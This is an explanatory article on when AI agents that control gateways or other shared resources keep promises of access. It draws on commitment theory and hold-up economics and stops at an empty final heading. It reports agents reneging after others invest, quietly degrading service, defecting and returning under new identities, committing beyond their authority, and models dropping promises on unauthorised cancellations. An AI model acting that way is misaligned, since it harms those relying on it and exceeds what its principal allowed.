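# Commitment-keeping between AI agents that control shared resources

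## Shared resources, promised access and AI agents: the basic terms

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by calling tools, trading, or deciding who may use a service. Some agents depend on others. One agent may run the gateway through which another reaches a database, or allocate the hours on a computing cluster that another needs to finish a job. Research on commitment-keeping between AI agents examines what happens after the agent in control agrees to give access, particularly when it will break the agreement and what can prevent that.

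Economists have long studied commitment-keeping between firms that depend on one another's facilities. In the 1990s, computer scientists developed precise terms for promises between software agents, and those terms still fit agents built on language models fairly well.

### Agents, principals and controllers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next one. An agent's abilities depend on its tools. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists tools for searching the web, running code, calling other services' programming interfaces, and controlling other software or hardware. An agent comes to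 control a resource when somebody gives it a tool that grants and withdraws access, so that those decisions go through the agent.

An agent normally acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. One principal can run many agents, and many copies of the same agent. Reid and colleagues call each running copy, with its own working context, an instance. They also caution that words such as "negotiate" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying understanding or intent. The same caution applies to "promise", though anyone who relies on an agent's promise can still lose a good deal if it is broken.

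The controller is the party that can grant, price, degrade or withdraw access, and the access seeker is the party that relies on that access. An agent that controls a data gateway can issue a key, set a fee per request, cap the number of requests per minute, put one customer's requests behind another's, or cancel the key. Issuing or cancelling a key is a visible act, but fees, caps and queue positions are matters of degree, and a controller can change them substantially without formally withdrawing access.

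A gateway differs from a common reservoir, which many parties draw on and nobody controls. For example, hundreds of agents might query a free public data server at once until it slows down for everybody. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which agents each sensibly pursue their own principal's goals and together degrade a finite resource. Nobody has broken a promise, because nobody was in a position to make one. With a gateway, the access seeker can be shut out even when the resource is plentiful and the controller could serve everyone. Either case can turn into the other. A reservoir gains a controller, for instance, when somebody starts metering its use.

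### The gateway example

Agent A runs a data gateway for its principal. Agent B works for a different principal and needs the data behind the gateway. The gateway has its own formats and login procedure, so B must first spend 8 (in thousands of dollars, say) to adapt its system, and the adaptation is useless with any other gateway. Once B has adapted, access is worth 22 to B. The two agents agree on a fee of 10, which B pays when access begins.

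B has to spend its 8 before it gets anything. Economists call this a relationship-specific investment, and they call it hold-up when the other side uses that spending to force worse terms. What, if anything, makes A stick to 10 once B has spent its 8? And should B spend the 8 if it cannot be sure of the answer?

A and B have different principals, which matters because a single company running both agents could quickly overrule A. Reid and colleagues distinguish that situation from two others: organisations whose agents meet under an agreed set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. In both of those, no single organisation controls both agents and can reverse what has happened, so getting redress takes as long as people and courts need to act.

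### What a commitment is

The standard definition of a commitment goes back to the computer scientist Munindar Singh. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) treats a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a state of affairs and a context. The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the state of affairs. The context is the group or institution within which the two parties deal, and it settles their disputes.

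Most promises are conditional, and later work included the condition in the definition. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, gives the example "if you pay, I will deliver the goods". Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, write the general form as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent (the promised result) if the antecedent (the condition) holds. An unconditional promise is the special case in which the condition is already true. In the gateway example, A is the debtor, B is the creditor and the result is access. The right condition is less obvious, and B's 8 depends on it.

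A commitment in this sense is a fact about two parties, and Singh's retrospective essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* argues that it can exist, or fail to exist, whatever they believe or intend. Earlier standards for messages between software agents instead defined a message by the sender's private beliefs. Liu's *The Civilization Framework* (2026) recounts how this contributed to the standards' failure, since no outsider could check whether anybody complied. The social definition of commitment suits language models because an outsider can check whether B got access and what B paid without establishing whether A "meant" its promise.

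The four-part formula no longer includes the context, but Singh kept it in the theory. In his eBay example, a seller commits to a buyer to ship the goods, and eBay, as the context, might penalise a seller who does not. On the open internet, A and B may have no such third party to penalise a broken commitment.

### How a commitment ends

A new commitment is conditional. When its condition is met, the commitment becomes "detached" and the debtor owes the result outright. A detached commitment can end in several ways, and some commitments end before they are detached.

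| Ending | What happens | In the gateway example |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The promised result comes about | B gets access for 10 |
| Broken | The condition has come true and the debtor cancels or does not deliver | B has adapted its system and A will not serve it for 10 |
| Released | The creditor lets the debtor off | B no longer needs the data and tells A so |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws before the condition has come true | A closes the gateway while B is still making up its mind |
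| Expired | The condition does not come true in time | B has not adapted by the agreed date |

*Tosca* (2017), a paper on running such commitments in software, gives an example of how deadlines distinguish the last row from the second. A merchant quotes a price. The customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship. If the customer doesn't pay on time, the commitment expires and the merchant owes nothing. If the customer pays on time but the merchant doesn't ship on time, the merchant has violated the commitment.

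According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, a debtor terminates a commitment if it cancels before the condition comes true, and violates it if it cancels afterwards. Suppose A commits to giving B access if B pays 10. B spends its 8 on the adaptation, and A cancels the day before B is due to pay. Under the formal rule, A hasn't violated the commitment because B hadn't yet paid, but B has still lost 8 by relying on A.

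Adding the adaptation to the condition does not protect B. Singh illustrates his rule for two-part conditions with a pharmacy that commits to deliver medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to deliver if the customer pays. Likewise, once B has adapted, A owes access only if B pays, and A can still withdraw without a violation. B is protected if the adaptation is the whole condition and the fee is part of the result, as in "if B adapts its system, A will give it access for 10". The parties could also limit cancellation directly. Singh lets a policy govern when a debtor may cancel, from at will to never, and he held that the terms for revoking a commitment matter as much as the terms for satisfying it.

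"Reneging" therefore covers more than "violating". A reneges if it withdraws or worsens the terms after B has relied on them, even if the formal record would show at most a cancellation.

Another difficulty is who may release an agent from a commitment. In Singh's scheme, the creditor or the context may do so, but never the debtor. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether current models follow a similar rule. They scripted a team chat in which an assistant promised a colleague to do something, such as book a room, once a condition held. Later someone called it off, often someone other than that colleague. With no written policy on who may cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after another team member cancelled it directly, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Part of this is forgetting, since the two models also dropped 31% and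 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite fault, going ahead in 69% of runs after the person it had promised told it not to.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise reduced unauthorised drops from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol, counting hints as well as direct cancellations. It did little for the small model. The set-up gave no model a reason to break its promise, so these drops are bookkeeping errors, but B would lose its access whether the drop was a mistake or deliberate.

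Engineers have begun to build the life cycle into working systems. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which each delegated task carries a record that moves from requested to agreed and then to an outcome such as discharged or violated. To finish a task, an agent must submit evidence, which the delegating agent checks against a criterion they agreed beforehand. New terms take effect only when both agents accept them, so an agent can renegotiate a commitment but can't change it unilaterally. Teams using the protocol scored up to 18.7 points higher on task performance than teams using rival methods. But the agents on each team shared one mission, so none of them stood to gain from breaking a commitment, and the result is weak evidence about a controller like A.

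### Four ways to renege

Suppose B has spent its 8 and A no longer wants to honour the agreement. A can refuse access outright by cancelling B's key. It can raise the price from 10 to 18. It can keep the price at 10 but worsen the service, say by cutting B from a thousand requests a minute to ten. Finally, if A's principal launches a product that competes with B's, A can favour itself by moving that product's requests to the front of the queue.

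B will notice a refusal or a higher price at once. B will find it harder to tell whether worse service is deliberate, because a slow gateway may simply be overloaded. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a board game for language models with the same ambiguity. One player agrees to pay for some of the other's moves, but may later withhold the payment or run out of chips. The other player loses the move in both cases.

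Whether A has kept its promise depends largely on how the parties described the promised result. If A promised only "access" and allows B ten requests a minute, A has arguably kept its word. A usable promise specifies the volume, the response time and how the parties will measure both. Even under such a promise, A can still favour itself. It may serve every request B paid for but serve a rival faster, and B may lose its customers as a result. This is a breach only if A promised equal treatment.

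### How AI agents differ from firms

Firms break promises too. When a firm keeps its promises, it is often because it has a name customers remember, assets it can lose, and a legal status that lets others sue it. An AI agent has none of these by default.

An operator can easily copy an agent, restart it, or swap the model inside it. The instance that agreed to the fee of 10 may no longer exist when B finishes adapting. If the agreement was stored only in that instance's working context, its successor has no record of it and reneges without having decided to. Singh's theory has an operation for this case, delegation, which moves the debtor's role to another agent, but someone has to carry it out, and the record has to survive. Wei and colleagues found that when models kept a written ledger of their own commitments, four of five stopped carrying out promises that the creditor had already released.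 With both the ledger and the cancellation policy, gpt-6-luna got 83% of cases fully right, against 49% with the policy alone.

Replaceability also weakens reputation. Wyse and colleagues start from the premise that operators can create and terminate agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation on which long-term reciprocity depends. They conclude that an agent's promise is "cheap talk", a message that binds nobody and that the sender gives up nothing to send. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent in an open environment can defect and then return under a new identifier. A firm can also dissolve and reopen under another name, but that takes paperwork and leaves traces. How far the premise holds depends on what B can see. If B knows who A's principal is, reputation can attach to the principal, whichever instance of A is answering.

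Agents also own nothing by default, because the law does not recognise them as persons. The gateway that A runs and any money A can spend belong to its principal or to somebody else. A fine therefore takes no money from A itself, and it deters A only if the principal responds to the loss by changing A's instructions, or if those instructions already tell A to protect the principal's money.

For the same reason, B cannot sue A. It has to make its claim against the person behind A, and Liu notes that since the 1990s, electronic-transactions statutes have attributed the acts of automated agents to whoever deploys them. That works as long as such a person exists. Reid and colleagues point to agents that have no accountable principal, either because someone set them up to act for themselves or because the human who ran them has died.

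This makes the first of the four parts, the debtor, harder to identify than it looked. In the software the debtor is agent A, but in law it is most likely A's principal, and A may promise something its principal has not authorised. Reid and colleagues include this among their failure modes, describing an agent that makes a binding commitment to another organisation beyond its current authority, often because the system checked that authority only when the task began. B may have spent its 8 on such a promise.

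## Theory: why sunk investment invites a broken promise

In the gateway example, B spends 8 to adapt its system and pays A a fee of 10 for access worth 22. If serving B costs A nothing and both keep to the agreement, B ends up with 22 − 10 − 8 = 4 and A with 10, for a total surplus of 14.

Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the last move. Suppose B has adapted and A announces that the fee is now 21. B ends up with 22 − 21 − 8 = −7 if it pays and −8 if it walks away, because the 8 is already spent. So B pays, and A earns 21 instead of the 10 it would have earned by keeping its word. B can work this out before it spends anything, so it does not adapt and gets zero instead of losing 7. The two forgo the whole surplus of 14.

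A loses too, since it earns nothing instead of 10. B would adapt if it could rely on a fee of 14 or less, so A would do better if it could bind itself to such a fee.

Suppose B thinks A will keep to 10 with probability p and otherwise demand 21. B's expected gain from adapting is then 4p − 7(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 7/11, or about 64%.

The example also gives A all the bargaining power, because A names a fee and B can only accept or refuse it. Giving the controller less bargaining power reduces the hold-up problem but doesn't remove it. If the two split the 22 evenly after B has adapted, B pays 11, nets 3 and still adapts. But B would turn down any adaptation that cost more than 11, although adapting is worthwhile at any cost below 22.

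### How much a controller can take

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to show how much one party can extract from another. The owner has installed the press for one publisher, who pays $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and the fixed cost is $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Moved elsewhere, the press would bring in $1,000 a day. Its "quasi-rent", the amount it earns beyond what is needed to keep it where it is, is therefore $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. The publisher can capture only about $2,000 of this, because a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press on the same site, and the first must pay slightly more than that to keep it.

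In the gateway example, B is better protected if it has an alternative. With no other gateway, A can raise the fee from 10 to almost 22 and gain nearly 12. If a second gateway accepts the same adaptation and charges 13, A can't charge more than 13. B then nets at least 1, so it adapts even if it expects A to break its promise. A data format that several gateways share therefore protects B without any promise from A.

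This can happen without a monopoly in the usual sense. A hundred gateways may compete for B's business, but once B adapts to one of them, it has only one supplier. Klein and colleagues also point out that either side can squeeze the other. The press owner can squeeze the publisher by alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, which the publisher would find hard to disprove in court.

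Even if nobody carries out the threat, it leads firms to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want and to choose less specialised equipment to avoid being locked in. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers, which can't wait for another printer, generally own their presses, while book publishers, which can wait, generally don't. That pattern fits the theory, but they offer it as an illustration, not a test.

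### Why a written contract may not help

A contract that fixes the fee at 10 may not protect B even if a court is ready to enforce it, partly because enforcement takes time. Klein and colleagues argue that the press owner can credibly threaten to remove the press, although doing so is illegal, because even a short interruption is expensive for a newspaper. If B's customers would leave after a week without data, A can extract a higher fee whatever a judge might decide months later.

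A contract may also fail to cover what happens. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares contracts with the goals that designers give AI systems, lists reasons why nobody writes one. The parties don't foresee everything, drafting and enforcing more clauses costs money, and a court can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. A party may also keep quiet to protect private information. For example, B might hesitate to ask for compensation of 12 if A cuts it off, because A could infer from the figure how much access is worth to B.

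Language models can probably draft long contracts cheaply, which would weaken the argument from drafting costs. They help much less when a court can't check the facts. Hart and Moore (1988) built their analysis in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* on that problem. The parties may be unable to describe the possible circumstances well enough for an outsider to verify later which of them occurred. Suppose A may raise the fee if its own costs rise. If a court can't tell whether they have risen, A can claim a rise whenever it likes, even when B knows the claim is false.

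The parties could try to fill such gaps with a procedure for revising the price. Moore and Hart found that this helps less than one might hope, because the parties can always rescind the old contract and sign a new one. For example, a clause might shut B out for good if A ever demands more than 10. Once A has demanded 21, enforcing the clause would destroy access worth 22, so both parties do better by cancelling it and settling on some price in between. A can foresee this, so the clause doesn't deter it.

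Economists disagree about how widely this pessimism applies. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that sufficiently elaborate contracts can handle circumstances that nobody could describe in advance. Hart and Moore replied the same year that those contracts fail if the parties can renegotiate. Much therefore depends on whether anything can stop two parties from changing a deal that both now want to change.

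### Ownership as control

Klein and colleagues concluded that as assets become more specialised, contracting generally becomes costlier relative to common ownership, so one firm will tend to own both assets. The economist Oliver Williamson developed a similar argument in a 1979 article and a 1985 book. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, accepted the problem but thought the explanation didn't show why a self-interested owner who sells out and becomes a self-interested employee would stop behaving opportunistically.

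Their answer starts with a definition of ownership. A contract can grant specific rights, such as the right to a thousand copies of a book. Any right it doesn't mention is a residual right, which belongs to the owner of the asset. If a publisher wants a second print run that its contract with the printer doesn't cover, the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

In the model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify. Later they learn how best to use the assets, and they can bargain over that at no cost. Grossman and Hart assume this bargaining always reaches the efficient use, so the second print run goes ahead if it is worth doing. Ownership determines how the gain is divided, because the owner can refuse to go ahead. A manager who expects a poor share of the gain invests too little at the start.

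Suppose A and B have a contract for data in the current format, and a new format arrives that B needs. The contract doesn't cover it, so A's principal decides whether to provide it and can charge for it. If B's principal bought the gateway, B could adapt without the risk that A's principal would demand a high price. But whoever ran the gateway before would no longer be sure of the returns from improving it, and would improve it less. The new owner can't solve this by promising to interfere only when it is useful, because residual rights are the powers that nobody managed to specify in advance. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose investment gains the most from it, after allowing for what the other party's investment loses.

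An AI agent fits this theory awkwardly because it owns nothing by default. Grossman and Hart treat ownership as the power to exercise control, and they note that shareholders delegate that power to a board. An agent that runs a gateway also holds delegated control. Its principal keeps the residual rights as long as the principal can rewrite the agent's instructions or take away its tools, but the agent makes the day-to-day choices on matters the contract doesn't cover.

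### A second game, with four contracts

Experimenters have used another version of the hold-up problem with people and, more recently, with AI agents. *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz) introduced it, and *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out its solution. In this version the seller invests, and can spend c = 8 to adapt a unit for one buyer, which raises the unit's value to that buyer from L = 10 to H = 22. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller adapted it, but no court can verify this, so the contract can't make the price depend on it. Adapting the unit adds 12 of value at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 4.

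Both parties first decide whether to take part, and each earns 0 if either declines. The seller then decides whether to adapt. What happens next depends on the contract, whose price is K = 15.

| Contract | Seller's payoff if it adapts | Seller's payoff if it doesn't | Predicted outcome (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the buyer names a price | 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 | No adaptation (0, 10) |
| Fixed price: the sale takes place at 15 | 15 − 8 = 7 | 15 | The buyer refuses to sign (0, 0) |
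| Option: the buyer may buy at 15, otherwise no sale | 15 − 8 = 7 | 0 | Adaptation (7, 7) |
| Renegotiable option: the buyer may buy at 15 or name its own price | 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 | No adaptation (0, 10) |

Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt the unit. The seller has no other customer, so the buyer offers 0 for the unit, adapted or not. (If the buyer suspects that the seller would turn down 0 out of indifference, it offers 1, and nothing else changes.) Adapting costs the seller 8 and brings in no extra money, so the seller does not adapt. Telling both sides that 15 is the usual price, without binding either of them, changes none of this.

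A fixed price stops the buyer from forcing the price down later, but it also removes the seller's reason to adapt the unit. The seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts the unit, and saves 8 if it doesn't. The buyer would then be paying 15 for a unit worth 10, so it doesn't sign.

Under the option, the buyer gains 22 − 15 = 7 by buying an adapted unit and would lose 5 on an unadapted one, so it buys only if the seller has adapted. The seller earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise. The option works even though no court can verify the adaptation, because the buyer's decision whether to buy replaces a court's finding.

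The result is the same for any price K between 10 and 22. At K = 9 the buyer would buy even the unadapted unit, so adapting would only add to the seller's costs. The price must also cover the investment. If adapting cost 16, a seller who adapted and sold at 15 would lose 1.

The scheme fails if the buyer can let the option lapse and then make its own offer. Buying an adapted unit at 15 leaves the buyer 7, while letting the option lapse and offering 1 leaves it 21. The seller accepts the offer because it has already spent 8, and losing 7 is better than losing 8. The seller foresees this and doesn't adapt, just as it wouldn't without a contract.

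The ordinary option therefore needs something to prevent a sale that both parties want. Once the option has lapsed, the seller holds a unit worth 22 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else, so both would gain from ignoring the contract and trading. The buyer also has a reason to resist the option, since it expects 10 with no contract and only 7 with the option. The seller could get the buyer's consent by paying it between 3 and 7 at signing, which would leave both at least as well off as with no contract.

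### Whose value the investment raises

In the gateway example, B gains from its own investment, spending 8 to make access worth 22 to it. In the second game, the seller invests and the buyer gains, which Hoppe and Schmitz call a "cooperative" investment. This difference determines how much a contract can achieve when the parties can renegotiate.

An option to buy access at 10 protects B even if A can propose any new price. If A asks for 21, B can refuse, exercise the option, and net 22 − 10 − 8 = 4, as planned. Renegotiation does no harm because B can fall back on the contract, and that fallback is worth more if B has adapted. The seller in the second game has no fallback that adapting makes more valuable. With an option to deliver at 15 whether or not the buyer wanted the unit, it would collect 15 without adapting, just as under the fixed price. Its investment raises the unit's value to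 the buyer but not what the seller can claim under the contract, unless a court can verify the adaptation.

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, returned to Moore and Hart's model but assumed that courts could verify whether the seller had delivered. Simple options, which let the seller decide whether to deliver and set a payment for each case, were then enough to produce efficient investment, even without control over how the parties renegotiated. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) reached a similar conclusion about the ordinary damages that a party owes for breaking a contract. As Yao and colleagues explain, both results concern investments that raise the investor's own value. For investments that benefit the other party, Che and Hausch (1999) showed that a contract open to renegotiation may do no better than having no contract.

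Damages protect B in the same way as the option, but how well they do so depends on how the court measures them. If A refuses access at the fee of 10 and the court awards B the 12 it would have gained after paying that fee, B ends up with 12 − 8 = 4 and has no reason to accept a higher fee. To win that award, B must prove that access was worth 22 to it. If B can prove only its outlay of 8, refusing a higher fee leaves it with 8 − 8 = 0, so A can raise the fee to 14 before B prefers to refuse.

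An access seeker that adapts its own system is therefore in the more favourable case, at least if a court can establish that the controller broke its promise. A gateway's logs can show whether it answered a request, but a controller that can degrade the service without being detected can make B's option at 10 worth very little.

A controller that adapts its facility to one access seeker puts itself in a worse bargaining position. Suppose A spends 8 on a data feed built to B's requirements. The feed is valuable only to B, so B can now threaten to walk away unless A cuts the fee. A fixed fee would protect A's income but give A no reason to build the feed well. In many real arrangements both sides make investments like this, since access seekers also spend money on things that mainly benefit the controller, such as keeping logs and limiting their own traffic.

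### Investment by users and agent providers on a platform

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a setting with that mixture. A user wants an AI agent to operate her account on a platform, for instance to compare products or make bookings. The platform is the controller, and the user and the agent's provider are on the access seeker's side. The question is who decides whether she may use an agent to do what she may already do by hand.

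All three parties invest first: the user in setting up workflows and monitoring, the agent provider in adapting to the platform, and the platform in infrastructure and security. Each investment makes the others more productive. The agent can also do harm, through privacy leaks or extra load. The expected harm is r/(1 + mi), where r is the baseline risk, i is the agent provider's investment, and m measures how well that investment reduces the risk.

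The parties then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the three could have joined. The user's payoff comes to one sixth of the following sum:

- twice the value the three create together, net of harm
- plus what the user and agent provider could earn without the platform
- plus what the user and platform could earn without the agent provider
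- minus twice what the agent provider and platform could earn without the user.

Changing who holds control changes only the second item. If the platform may ban agents at will, the user and agent provider can earn nothing without its consent. If the user has a protected right to delegate, they can still earn a reduced amount without that consent, and this fallback grows with their investments. A protected right therefore raises the return on each one's investment by a sixth of what that investment adds to the fallback. Under the paper's assumptions, the user and agent provider invest at least as much with the protected right as under the platform's veto. This is the mechanism in Grossman and Hart, except that the asset is an account instead of a factory. Unlike B, who faced a demand for 21, the user and agent provider still invest something under the veto, because the bargaining rule never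 lets the platform take everything.

The protected right leaves a different problem. When the agent provider spends more on safety, much of the benefit goes to others, and the bargaining rule returns only a third of it to the provider. The provider therefore spends too little on this part of the investment, which is cooperative in the terms of the second game.

Zhang and Xu propose a conditional rule called Certified Delegation. An authority sets a maximum expected harm, h. If the agent provider invests at least (r/h − 1)/m, its expected harm is no greater than h and the platform may not exclude the agent merely for being automated. Below that level, the platform keeps its veto. The prospect of protected access gives the provider a reason to invest more in safety, but it may not be enough. In the paper's numerical example, the best standard requires more investment than the provider would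 choose for access alone. Zhang and Xu suggest closing the gap with subsidies or compliance bonds. They also warn that a platform running the certification itself could use safety requirements to raise its rivals' costs.

The propositions deserve more weight than the simulations, because Zhang and Xu chose the simulation parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Some of the reported figures also don't match the formulas. With r = 0.15 and m = 2, an investment of 1.96 gives an expected harm of about 0.03, but the results table lists 0.020.

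The model assumes that the platform's investment doesn't affect what the user and agent provider can earn without its cooperation. This favours the user's side, because protecting the user's and agent provider's access then costs the platform money without directly weakening its incentive to invest. Grossman and Hart's main warning was that taking control away from an owner weakens that incentive. An agent working inside an account still relies on the platform's servers and security, so a fuller model would probably show a greater downside to limiting the platform's control.

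## Theory: when a promise of access is credible

Once B has spent its 8, A earns 11 more by charging 21 than by keeping to 10. A's promise to charge 10 is credible only if something offsets that gain or stops A from charging 21. Even when two parties would both gain if both committed to a contract, each may lack a reason of its own to comply. According to *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), that reason can come from repeated dealings, the harm of a bad reputation, or a third party that enforces the terms.

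### Penalties

Suppose A owes a penalty F if it charges more than 10, and B proves the breach and collects with probability p. Breaking the promise then earns A 21 − pF on average, and keeping it earns 10, so A keeps its word if F is at least 11/p. The penalty must be at least 11 if B is certain to collect, 22 if B collects half the time, and 110, or eleven times the fee, if B collects one time in ten.

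In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) similarly treated a commitment as a penalty that someone attaches to every action except the promised one. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the commitment, everyone can see that the commitment won't hold. He also held that enforcing a promise requires an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Agreements not to discriminate, for example, work only if the parties define discrimination in objective terms that someone can check. A's promise not to favour its own principal's product is an agreement of this kind.

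Deliberately slow service is harder to prove than a refusal or a higher fee, so p is lower and the penalty must be higher. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that parties often avoid this problem by tying the bargain to something they can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales rather than effort. A and B could likewise agree that a response time above half a second counts as a breach, whatever the cause.

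Such a rule will sometimes punish A for an accident. If A pays the penalty with probability q even when it keeps its word, the penalty must be at least 11/(p − q). With p at one half and q at one tenth, the minimum penalty is 27.5, and an honest A loses 2.75 on average, more than a quarter of its fee. If an honest A is as likely to pay as a dishonest one, no penalty will deter A from breaking its word.

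A penalty also requires somebody who can pay it. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Without it, a corporation couldn't make a promise that others would rely on, and so couldn't borrow or sign contracts. A contractor with no assets has a similar problem, because suing it would recover nothing. An AI agent can't be sued and has no assets of its own, so the penalty has to fall on its principal.

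### Bonds

A bond is a penalty paid in advance. A deposits 22 before B adapts, loses it if B proves a breach, and otherwise gets it back. The bond has to be as large as the penalty because B still has to prove the breach. Unlike a later penalty, a bond works even if A's principal has little money left by the time B wins its claim. If the principal has only 6 left, B can collect only 6 of a 22 penalty. With p at one half, A then expects to lose 3 by breaking its promise, well below the 11 it gains.

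The drawback is that A's principal must set aside 22 to earn a fee of 10. A gateway with a hundred customers would need deposits totaling 2,200. One deposit of 22 couldn't safely cover all of them, because A could then break a hundred promises at once, gaining 1,100 and losing 22.

Somebody also has to hold the money. If B holds it, B can refuse to give it back, so A is now the one exposed to hold-up. A neutral holder avoids this but must be able to judge whether A broke its promise.

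Schelling discussed an older version of the bond, the exchange of hostages. The recipient may not know how much the giver values the hostage. For example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he is fond of her. Firms largely avoid this problem by using money, but some of the problem remains when A is an AI agent, because B doesn't know how much weight A's instructions give to the deposit.

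### Repeated dealing

A may also keep its word because it wants B's business later. Suppose B needs the data every month, must spend 8 each month to adapt to a new format, and will leave for good if A ever charges more than 10. Let d be the weight A gives to next month's income relative to this month's. It reflects both A's patience and the chance that there will be a next month. Keeping its word earns A

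10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d),

and breaking it earns 21 once. A therefore keeps its word if d is at least 11/21, or about 0.52.

For this to work, B has to notice the breach, but it doesn't have to prove it to a court. If degrading the service is worth 11 to A and B notices only half the time, d must be at least 11/16, or about 0.69.

B's threat to leave depends on B having to adapt every month. If one adaptation lasted for years, B would gain 1 a month by staying at a fee of 21 and nothing by leaving, so it would stay, and A could charge 21 every month.

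Even with monthly adaptation, B may find it hard to stay away, because the two parties lose a surplus of 14 for every month they don't deal. If B returns after one month, A gains 11 by breaking its word and loses at most 10, so it breaks its word however patient it is. If B stays away for two months, A keeps its word when d + d² is at least 1.1, which requires d to be at least about 0.66. B loses 4 for each month it stays away.

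Sajja and Zimmermann call a party that complies until it sees a breach, and then protects itself, a "rational conditional complier". B follows this strategy, but it doesn't protect B in a single deal, because B sees the breach only after spending its 8.

**A known last round.** Suppose both parties know that their dealings end after twelve months. In month twelve A has no future business to protect, so it will charge 21, and B won't adapt. Since B won't adapt in month twelve whatever A does, A has nothing to lose by charging 21 in month eleven either. The same reasoning applies back to month one, so B never adapts. If the end date is uncertain, the promise's credibility depends on the chance of another month, which must be at least 52% even if A is perfectly patient. An agent whose operator will retire it on an announced date has the same problem as A in the twelve-month case, unless its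 successor inherits its record.

Repeated dealing also depends on B recognising A, and Wyse and colleagues note that operators can replace agents at will. If A can return the next month as an agent that B doesn't recognise, it can charge 21 every month without penalty. If a new identity costs k, payable when A returns, A keeps its word only if k is at least 11/d. With d at 0.9, that is about 12, more than a month's fee. B could refuse to deal with any agent it doesn't know, but that would also shut out honest newcomers.

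A public record of breaches helps less if A can cheat many customers at once. Suppose A has ten customers, and all of them leave if it cheats one. Cheating one customer then costs A 100 a month in lost fees, so A keeps its promise if d is at least 0.10. But A can gain 110 by cheating all ten in the same month, which raises the threshold back to 0.52.

Schelling proposed dividing a single deal into small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, each may cheat once the other has paid. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. B could divide its adaptation into eight modules, each costing 1 and opening an eighth of the data, and start each module only after A has delivered the data for the previous one. A still has a reason to cheat on the last module. In strict logic, B should therefore not build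 it, which gives A a reason to cheat on the module before, and so on back to the first. But if B tries the method and A cheats at the first opportunity, B loses less than 1 instead of 7. The method is useless if the adaptation does nothing until it is complete, as with a login procedure.

When d is above 0.52, A's promise can hold, but it may not. If B expects a breach and never adapts, A has no future income to protect and so no reason to behave better. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) illustrates this kind of trap with a game in which two players are either friendly or aggressive. Each earns 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, and each does best by matching the other, so either pattern can last. History or custom may determine which one does.

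### Removing the choice

Penalties, bonds and future business make charging 21 unprofitable for A, but A can still do it. A could instead give up the ability to charge 21. Schelling's best-known idea is that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Myerson credits Schelling's 1960 book with drawing game theorists' attention to commitment, which many earlier models had assumed.

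Some of Schelling's examples involve negotiators who act for someone else. A principal can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and show them to the other side. Or it can hand the decision to someone with different incentives, as a driver does by leaving a claim to an insurance company that has a reputation to protect. Others are mechanical, such as the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff because a robber gains nothing by threatening them.

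A's principal could similarly install a rule that opens the gateway to B for a fee of 10 and that nobody can change for a year. B then needs less evidence afterward, because A cannot raise the fee. But before B spends its 8, it must establish that the rule exists, that the rule controls the real gateway, and that A's principal cannot bypass it. B also needs the rule to cover the speed of the service.

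### Programs that read each other

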